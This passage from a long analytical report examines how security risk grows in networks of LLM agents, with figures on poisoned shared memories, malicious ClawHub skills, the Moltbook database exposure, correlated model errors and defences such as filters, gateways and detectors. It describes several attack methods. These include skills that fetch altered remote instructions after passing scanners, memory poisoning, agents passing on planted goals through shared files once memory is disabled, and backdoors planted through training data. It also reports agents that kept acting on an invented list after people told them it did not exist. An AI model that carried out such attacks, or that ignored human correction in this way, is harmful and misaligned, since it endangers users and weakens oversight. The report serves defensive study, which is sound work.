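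More links often made the population harder to change. When Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents at random, those agents had to make up 13% of a network with four links per agent to overturn the word that Phi-4 preferred, and 29% of a fully connected network. The required share rose from 12% to 17% for GPT-4o but fell from 31% to 24% for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding links protects the convention for the first two models, probably because each agent hears from more of the majority. In a simple epidemic, by contrast, adding links with the same p always helps the attack.

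If the critical share stays the same as the population grows, the number of attackers needed grows linearly, and a lone compromised agent achieves nothing however many others it can contact. But an attacker may be able to create the required minority easily. In another Microsoft Research test, three fake accounts contacted an agent about a fictitious audit, each naming the other two as independent auditors, and many agents handed over information. In the false-claim test described earlier, the attacker had to manipulate only one agent into posting the claim and nudge a few others to support it, and the post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. One agent wrote 108 of them, so counting comments would greatly exaggerate how many agents had joined in.

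### The range of sizes tested

None of these experiments varied n widely enough to fit an exponent for how far an attack spreads from one agent. Xie and colleagues used five agents in their calibration tests, and Microsoft's relay attack reached six. The groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ranged from 3 to 12 agents, and the share infected barely correlated with group size. A constant share would mean that the number of pairs grows quadratically, but the trend differed between models, and the larger groups also ran for longer. The 30-agent groups started with more infected files, and the researchers advise against comparing them directly with the smaller ones.

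Passaro and colleagues varied n from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, but only to study how a population settles on a word. They measured the share needed to overturn a convention in populations of 10,000 agents only. Their results show why small groups may be a poor guide to large ones. In a network with four links per agent, populations based on GPT-4o settled on "he" over "she" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000.

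The two kinds of growth are also hard to tell apart in small groups. An attack that reaches four other agents in a group of 12 might reach four in a group of any size, or it might reach a third of any group. In a group of 120 with the same number of links per agent, it would reach four agents in the first case and about forty in the second.

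## Shared stores, models and platforms

Two agents that have never exchanged a message can still fail together if they read the same memory, run on the same model or depend on the same website. Experiments that trace an attack from one agent to the next can miss these failures, because the agents may not be linked.

### Memories that many agents write to

If k agents can all read and write one document, there are k connections to the document and k(k − 1) ordered routes by which one agent can influence another. The network is a star with the document at its centre. The orchestrator in the small firm runs a model that might refuse to pass on an instruction, but agents that read a shared document receive whatever it contains, even if they join months later.

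The number of routes depends on how many agents can write. If only five of fifty agents have write permission, there are 245 routes (5 × 49) instead of 2,450. The number grows linearly if the firm adds only readers.

When every agent can write, exposure grows quadratically at first and then more slowly. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of adding a harmful entry each month, and every agent reads every entry. The last column gives the average number of agents that read a harmful entry written by another agent.

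| Agents | Connections | Ordered routes | Agents exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | nearly 10,000 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 multiplies the exposure by 67, because there are more harmful entries and more readers for each one. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by only 16, because most agents were already exposed. Real agents usually retrieve only the entries that look relevant, so this slowdown would occur at a larger number of agents.

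Reid and colleagues describe a case with no attacker. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The mistake spread even though the agents ran on different companies' models.

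In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary entries mislead later users. They tested GPT-4o agents that served several users from one shared memory or conversation history. For example, one user might explain that "last year" means the past 12 months. If the agent stores that rule, it may give a wrong count to a later user who means the calendar year. Across three datasets, harmless entries changed 57% to 71% of later results. The researchers chose later tasks related to the stored entry, so the rate for two random users would be much lower. Rewriting entries before storing them cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat, but only from 71% to 33% in a hospital database, where the memory also held program code.

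Attackers can exploit the same weakness. According to *SMSR* (2026), the MINJA attack gets malicious records into a shared memory about 98% of the time, though a later user's agent must still retrieve a record and act on it. *MemoryDojo* found that all five memory systems it tested could be poisoned. In a simulation in *MEMSAD* (2026), five poisoned entries reached 90% of 20 agents within 14 steps. A filter that missed four of the five entries didn't delay the spread, but a stricter setting prevented it.

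Agents can also leave harmful goals for one another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put such goals in agents' instructions. The agents could save the goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead, which is also how infections spread in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

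### Poisoned registries

A public registry of skills is a shared store with a very large number of readers. Attackers poisoned ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw agents, on a large scale within weeks of the software's release. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February 2026 investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The attackers also inflated download counts so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

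Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an audit that found 341 among 2,857 skills, or 12%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 among 98,380, or 0.16%. The studies used different collections and probably different standards of proof, but 335 of the audit's 341 malicious skills came from the ClawHub campaign. The other six are about 0.2% of the skills audited, close to the lower estimate. A few active attackers can therefore matter more than the number of skills or agents.

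How much harm a malicious skill does depends on how many agents install it. In June 2026 the security company AIR tested this with a fake skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the skill sent agents to a web address for further instructions. AIR changed the content there after the skill had passed its checks. The figure of 26,000 is AIR's own, and the company sells security products. If the figure is right, one publisher reached all of those agents directly, without needing links between them.

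If a skill is popular with a fixed share of agents, the number of agents it can compromise grows linearly with the population. But popularity is very uneven. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the top 10% of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads. They also found that three security scanners disagreed about 38% of the 61,990 skills all three had checked. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads by August. The number of agents that downloaded them is probably lower, since one agent can download a skill repeatedly and attackers have faked such counts before.

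### Agents built on the same model

Agents that run on the same model can share a misaligned disposition as well as a flaw. If a model has learned to hide its mistakes from supervisors, every agent built on it may do so without being persuaded by another agent. Reid and colleagues cite research in which poisoning a small fraction of a model's training examples created a hidden behaviour that survived later training. The affected agents leaked confidential information with over 80% success. Every organisation that builds on such a model could inherit the behaviour.

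Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures. If each of n agents fails on a given day with probability q, the average is nq, which is linear in n, whether they fail together or separately. What changes is how much the number varies around that average. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance is

nq(1 − q) + n(n − 1)ρq(1 − q).

The second term contains the number of ordered pairs because every pair that tends to fail together makes the total less predictable. With 1,000 agents and q = 1%, an average of ten agents fail each day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures typical variation, is about 3. With ρ = 0.3, it is about 55. If all the agents always fail together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days. If ρ stays constant above zero as the number of agents grows, the variance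 grows quadratically, but the standard deviation grows only linearly.

Correlated behaviour can be harmful even if no agent makes a mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine thousands of buying agents switching to the cheapest supplier at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with demand, and the agents all move to the next one, where the same thing happens.

Using different models only partly reduces these correlations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong gave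 the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors don't account for the whole difference.

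How often each pair of models fails together doesn't determine how often all of them do. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, all three may be wrong together a quarter of the time or never, depending on the pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a test of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems the estimate is imprecise, and a few faulty questions or grading errors could produce the same result.

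Attacks also transfer between models, though unevenly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that collected attacks on 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), models from the same family or provider tended to share weaknesses. Mixing models may therefore protect well against crude attacks but much less against the best ones.

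### The monoculture argument

In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists made a similar argument about ordinary software in *CyberInsecurity*. Most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows, so one flaw could let an attacker disable most of them at once. They compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. The security engineer Marcus Ranum was among those who disagreed. A common objection is that an organisation running several systems has several sets of flaws to find and repair, and may look after each system less well.

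Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows when diversity helps. Suppose one model checks another's judgement of a claim. If the two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If a model and its checker are each wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, they make the same mistake on 4.2% of false claims. Replacing the checker with an equally accurate model from another family, so that ρ falls to 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. But if the new checker is wrong 20% of the time, the figure is 5.1%, which is higher than with the old checker.

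Those two correlations come from tests of 15 openly available models. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgement from its internal activity, using two methods. With one, pairing models from different families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that differences in accuracy matter more than differences in family. This supports the critics of the monoculture argument, at least for errors that no attacker caused. Using different models does provide some protection against an attacker looking for one flaw that works everywhere, since many attacks don't transfer between models.

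### The Moltbook database

On 31 January 2026 the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone could read and change its whole database. The website's public code contained a database key. That is normal for the kind of database Moltbook used, but Moltbook had not set up the rules that limit what the key can open. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what was exposed:

- login tokens for all of the roughly 1.5 million registered agents, which would let an attacker post and send messages as any of them
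- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included access keys for other services

Wiz also managed to edit an existing post. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into posts that thousands of agents were reading.

Reuters' *'Moltbook' social media site for AI agents had big security hole* (2026) gives smaller figures of more than 6,000 owners' email addresses and over a million credentials. The email figures are probably consistent, because Wiz found that 29,631 of the addresses belonged to people who had signed up early for a future product. Wiz doesn't report that any attacker used the flaw, so these numbers measure exposure, not damage.

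The fault exposed one login per agent, so the number of exposed logins grows in proportion to the number of agents, n. For 1.5 million agents, n log n is about 21 million (with natural logarithms) and n² is 2.25 trillion. An attacker could have used every stolen login to contact every other agent, but hijacking the same agent again adds little, so the number of agents limits the damage. The number of owners, only about 17,000 with an average of 88 agents each, may be a better measure of harm to people.

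Moltbook could have learned almost nothing about this risk by counting links. Holtz's reply network, whose data end on the same day, contains 5,981 agents, or 0.4% of those with exposed logins. Nearly all the others had no recorded links, but their logins were as exposed as those of the most connected agents.

### One repair for everyone

A shared platform can also be quick to repair. Moltbook secured its last exposed table just under three hours after Wiz described the problem, and the agents' owners didn't have to do anything. If each of the 17,000 owners had run a separate database with the same fault, some of those databases would probably still be open. Similarly, a company that runs a model for its customers can replace a vulnerable version for every agent at once. But the repair at Moltbook could not have recovered any logins already copied.

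Repairing a faulty component works less well when people have already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes altered versions of popular skills that an attacker had been publishing since July. The original account is gone, but on 26 November AIR still found the malicious files in 487 public code repositories, 413 of them copies made with the hosting site's copying feature. One malicious skill was still in a public catalogue, marked as having passed three security audits.

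Splitting agents among several platforms reduces the largest loss a single fault can cause, but not necessarily the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 agents use one platform that has a 1% chance each year of a fault that exposes every agent on it. The expected loss is ten agents a year. With ten independent platforms of 100 agents, each with the same 1% chance, the expected loss is still ten. A single fault now exposes 100 agents instead of 1,000, but the chance of at least one fault in a year rises from 1% to 9.6%. If the smaller operators are less careful and each platform has a 3% chance of a fault, the expected loss triples to 30 agents a year and the chance of at least one fault rises to 26%.

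## What the growth rates mean for testing and defence

Someone who runs 1,000 agents and wants to know which of them are unsafe together has 499,500 pairs to test, or twice as many if it matters which agent sends the first message.

### Testing pairs

The computing alone would make testing every pair a large job. The experiments in *MESA* took about 8,100 GPU-hours for 240,000 runs of small groups of agents, or two minutes per run. At that rate, one run per pair would take nearly 17,000 GPU-hours, or two months on the twelve GPUs used in *MESA*. One run is also too few to detect occasional failures reliably. If a pair fails in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and twenty runs still have a 36% chance. Twenty runs per pair would keep the twelve GPUs busy for more than three years, and changing the model would mean repeating the tests.

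Testing only linked pairs takes much less work than testing every pair. With ten links per agent, 1,000 agents form 5,000 linked pairs, and that number grows linearly with the population. But the tester has to know which channels are open, and has to test any unlinked pair if a channel later opens between them.

Testers can also reduce the number of tests by testing types of agent rather than individual agents. If the 1,000 agents are copies of 20 designs, there are 190 pairs of different designs and 20 pairs of the same design. Those 210 tests would also cover 10,000 agents built to the same designs. However, two copies of one design can differ in their permissions and in what they have read. With three levels of permission for each design, there are 60 kinds of agent and 1,830 pairs of kinds. If each kind can also work in four settings, there are 240 kinds and 28,920 pairs. The number of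 tests still grows with the square of the number of kinds the tester distinguishes, rather than the number of agents.

Hagag and colleagues provide some evidence of how much these differences matter. They kept the model (GPT-4o) and the harmful tasks the same and changed only how the group divided the work. An orchestrator with one agent to carry out its plans completed 5% of the harmful browser tasks. With two specialists it completed 38%, and with four, 31%. A tester who had approved the orchestrator with one helper would have had no warning of this. Results on harmless tasks wouldn't have revealed it either, because the three groups succeeded at 83%, 95% and 98% of them. Four specialists also completed fewer harmful coding tasks than two (18% against 26%), so counting agents wouldn't have predicted the results.

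Testing agents in pairs also misses failures that occur only among three agents, and 1,000 agents form 166 million groups of three. Yang and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless until the agents combine them.

### Choosing which channels to test

A tester who can't cover everything could start with the channels where an attack would do most damage. *MESA* ranks channels this way without using attack data. Six of its eight measures describe the shape of the network, such as whether a channel is the only route between two agents. The other two measure how much accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when the channel is removed and when it carries only empty filler. A channel's score is the average of its ranks on all eight measures.

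The researchers checked the ranking on a simulated customer service team that decided on refunds and repairs. They corrupted the messages on one channel at a time and counted how often the team's decision became wrong. The most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Testing the top-ranked tenth would have found 34% of the successful attacks, compared with 16% for a random tenth and 40% for a perfect ranking. These networks had only 4 to 14 channels, so a tenth means one or two channels, and it isn't clear how concentrated the damage would be in a network with thousands.

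The ranking was barely better than chance for a team writing software. Every agent on the team had the full specification and could check a suspicious message against it, so no channel mattered much more than the others.

The same experiments provide a small test of whether risk grows with the number of channels. Among five customer service agents, a corrupted channel led to a wrong decision about 35% of the time in a chain, which has 4 channels, and about 10% of the time in a complete network, which has 20. The total risk, calculated by adding these rates over all the channels, was 1.4 for the chain and 2.0 for the complete network. It was therefore only about 1.4 times as high with five times as many channels, probably because agents with more sources could correct a false message. An attacker who can corrupt only one channel would succeed more often against the chain.

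### Separate groups and gateways

A firm can also reduce the number of pairs itself. If it splits 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50 and lets nothing pass between groups, each group has 1,225 pairs and the total is 24,500, about 5% of the original number. With groups of a fixed size s, the total is

n(s − 1)/2,

which grows linearly with n. Two thousand agents in 40 groups have 49,000 pairs. But the firm must keep adding groups as it grows. If it keeps 20 groups and lets each reach 100 agents, there are 99,000 pairs, and growth is quadratic again.

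Most firms will want some content to pass between groups. One agent in each group can act as a gateway, handling everything that enters or leaves. If all the gateways can contact one another, every agent can again reach every other, which gives 999,000 reachable pairs for 1,000 agents. There are still far fewer linked pairs, as the table shows for the case where everyone within a group can communicate.

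| Agents per group | Gateways | Pairs within groups | Pairs of gateways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 19,900 | 21,900 |
| 10 | 100 | 4,500 | 4,950 | 9,450 |
| 50 | 20 | 24,500 | 190 | 24,690 |
| 100 | 10 | 49,500 | 45 | 49,545 |

Very small groups are not the best choice, because their many gateways form a large complete network of their own. Larger groups need fewer gateways, but an attack that gets into a group can compromise more agents.

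Gateways also need to block enough attempts to stop an attack from spreading between groups. Suppose an attack takes over every group it enters and then tries each of the other 19 groups once. It dies out if fewer than one in 19 attempts, or 5.3%, get past the gateways. With 40 groups, the limit is 2.6%. A filter that is good enough now may fail after the firm doubles its number of groups, unless each gateway connects to a fixed number of others.

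This arithmetic holds only if the groups share nothing else. If all 20 groups can write to one folder, content can pass between them without going through a gateway. Yang and colleagues make the general point that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect a system if another route leads to the same harm.

### What each measure changes

The main defences act on different quantities, so their effects depend on what is driving the risk.

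| Measure | Quantity it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Closing idle channels | Open channels | Attacks over channels in daily use |
| Limiting contacts | Contacts per agent (c) | The chance that one contact succeeds |
| Filtering or checking messages | Transmission probability (p) | The number of routes |
| Guarding or removing hubs | The spread threshold | Attacks between other neighbours |
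| Separating shared stores | Pairs connected through a store | Flaws in a shared model |

Limiting contacts and filtering messages both reduce the product cp, and near the threshold a modest reduction can have a large effect. In the earlier random network of 1,000 agents with c = 10 and p = 0.2, attacks were expected to succeed for 635,000 ordered pairs of agents. A filter that stops 40% of transmissions cuts this to about 98,000, and a 60% filter cuts it to about 4,000. Reducing each agent's contacts from ten to four would have the same effect as the 60% filter. These estimates assume that attempts are independent, but attempts on copies of the same model may not be.

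### Filters and detectors

*MESA* tested a filter that checks whether the claims in a message agree with the receiver's other evidence and withholds the message if they don't. The tests used two models and five topologies for the customer service team. The last column is the number of messages checked.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Performance on ordinary tasks | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
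| Top-ranked 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the top-ranked fifth of channels prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, with less than a quarter of the checks. But two-thirds of attacks succeeded even when the filter checked every channel. The filter also flagged about 14% of harmless messages, which explains why more monitoring made the team worse at its job.

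An attacker who knows which channels have a filter can use the others. In another test on small, sparse networks, the defender guarded two channels and the attacker corrupted three. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the attacker knew only the ranking, and 58% of the time when the attacker also knew which two channels were guarded. When the defender chose the two at random from the top four before each run, the 58% fell to 48%, but the 9% rose to 13%.

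Other defences look for compromised agents instead of bad messages. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on records of attacks in groups of eight agents. After each round of messages, the detector uses what each agent and its neighbours wrote to estimate how likely that agent is to be compromised. The system then cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags. The table shows the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds when the researchers used the detector on larger groups without retraining it.

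| Agents | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

Without the defence, the share of agents behaving wrongly shows no clear trend between 20 and 80 agents. A constant share would fit quadratic growth in total influence, but it would be little evidence of how an attack spreads from a single agent if the number of planted attackers rose with the size of the group. The defence worked at every size, but not against every attack. When attackers used false tool results against groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was higher with the defence than without it in all four topologies tested. The detector also acts only after some agents have been compromised.

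Later researchers found that the detector didn't transfer well to other kinds of task. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 2,000 recorded tasks, some of which had ended in unsafe behaviour. When it compared an unsafe record with a safe one, it gave the unsafe record the higher risk score 51% of the time, about as often as by chance. Retraining it on records of the same kind raised the figure to 70%. This makes protection more expensive for organisations that run different kinds of agents, because each kind needs labelled examples from its own work.

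Their own system, FGLGuard, lets several operators train one detector by sharing updates to it instead of their agents' messages. It reached 73% on the same records. In a live test of prompt injection, it reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 23%. A check takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Language models acting as guards took about 2.2 seconds and blocked 17% to 54% of harmless traffic. Detection was weakest in teams of three and better in teams of four to eight, so extra agents can give a defender more evidence, though they also give an attacker more targets.

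*SAIGuard* (2026) predicts what a message would do to its receiver and can stop it before delivery, while *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) looks for signs of compromise in the models' internal activity. Agents' ordinary mistakes are also hard to detect. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 methods for detecting them. The methods depended heavily on labelled examples, and their accuracy varied with the model behind the agents. Errors that set off others were among the hardest to detect, and these are the ones a defender most needs to catch early.

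There is little evidence on how any of these defences would perform in a growing network. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that 42 kept the same agents throughout. Only 18 reported the exact number of agents. They also note that researchers have studied recovery less than prevention, although cutting off a compromised agent doesn't repair the memories and permissions it has already changed.

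### Contacts, hubs and shared memory

Limiting contacts reduces spread but can deprive agents of useful second opinions. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can be both accurate and safe from spread. In their example, every agent is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90% of the time. If a false claim has about a 4% chance of crossing each link, the spread threshold is 25 links per agent, so 16 to 24 links meet both requirements. At 8%, the threshold falls to 12.5 links, and no network meets both. Models that share mistakes would need even more neighbours to reach 90%, if they could reach it at all.

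They also planted false claims in groups of six copies of Grok 4.3. When each agent had two, four or five links, the first agent misled 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 neighbours on average. The chance per link was one-third in every case, whereas in the small experiment by Xie and colleagues it fell as agents gained correspondents. This constant rate might also mean that the copies tended to accept or reject the same claims.

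An alternative to capping an agent's contacts is to cap the total number of messages it can send. Niu and colleagues show that if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, adding links doesn't change the threshold. A message cap would therefore suit agents that must be able to contact strangers. The software has to enforce the cap, because an attacker can tell a compromised agent to ignore its usual habits.

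When some agents have far more links than others, protecting these hubs is more efficient than protecting agents at random. In the earlier example, with 900 agents that had five links each and 100 hubs that had 55 each, the critical transmission probability was about 0.03. Stopping 100 random agents from passing on anything harmful would raise it only to about 0.035, while doing the same for the 100 hubs would raise it to about 0.56. These figures assume perfect filters, which no firm has. Protecting hubs is usually more practical than removing them, because they are often orchestrators that the system can't work without. If a firm can do without hubs, it could give every agent the same number of links, which Niu and colleagues show minimises spread for a given minimum number of links per agent.

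The evidence on shared memory is mixed. Hagag and colleagues compared groups of agents with private memories to groups in which every agent saw everything the others had done. In coding tasks, sharing raised the rate of harmful tasks completed from 17.5% to 23.8% in a star but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in a mesh. In browser tasks, sharing raised the number of harmless tasks a mesh completed from 34 to 41 out of 42, while harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%. Keeping memories private in that mesh would have sacrificed a good deal of useful work for very little safety. But the attacker in these tests was a user making harmful requests, and private memories should help more against an attacker who poisons the memory itself.

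### What closing links costs

The links that create risk also create the value that Metcalfe and his critics argued about. If agents' links are as uneven in value as Zipf's law implies, closing the least valuable ones should remove little of the network's value. This is an inference, since nobody has shown that the value of agents' links follows that law.

Cutting links can also remove much of a network's value, depending on how quickly a link's value falls with its rank. In a complete network of 1,000 agents, keeping only each agent's best 100 links would lose 31% of the value under Zipf's law. The loss would be about 0.5% if value falls with the square of rank, and 70% if it falls with the square root. Cutting each agent's contacts from 999 to 100 gives the same protection in all three cases, raising the critical transmission probability from 0.1% to 1%.

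The available measurements suggest that small teams often have more links than they need. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that AgentPrune removed some links with little effect on performance. *SafeSieve* (2025) gradually removes the links that seem to help least. It cut the amount of text processed by 12–28% while averaging 94% accuracy, and prompt injection lowered its accuracy by only 1.2%. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, the star had fewer links than the mesh but completed more of the harmless tasks (98% against 81%). It also completed more of the harmful ones.

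These teams were mostly working on test questions that every member could see. Links matter more when agents have to combine what each knows or agree on one answer. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the topology. In large groups, the success rate for coordination fell from above 90% to below 30% when the topology didn't suit the task. Sparse networks were adequate for tasks that agents could settle with their neighbours, but agreement among all agents was reliable only in a complete network. The task also affects which topology best withstands attack. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study in which chains did better on factual questions and complete networks did better on mathematics.

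Closing low-value links may also remove little of the risk. In *MESA*, a channel's usefulness helped to predict its danger. Adding the filler check to the measures of network shape raised the share of attacks found in the top-ranked fifth by 19 percentage points. This is partly because the study defined an attack as making the team reach a wrong decision, so a channel whose messages affect the decision is both useful and dangerous. The ranking gives no score to idle channels, which someone stealing data might prefer. A firm would have to find those by comparing its permissions with its message logs, and the busy channels would still need filters after it had closed the idle ones.

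Sometimes a firm can remove whole agents instead. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) reports that accuracy on three standard tests peaked within a narrow range of team sizes, and that adding agents with nothing relevant to contribute made results worse and raised costs. Cutting a team from twelve agents to eight reduces the possible pairs from 66 to 28.
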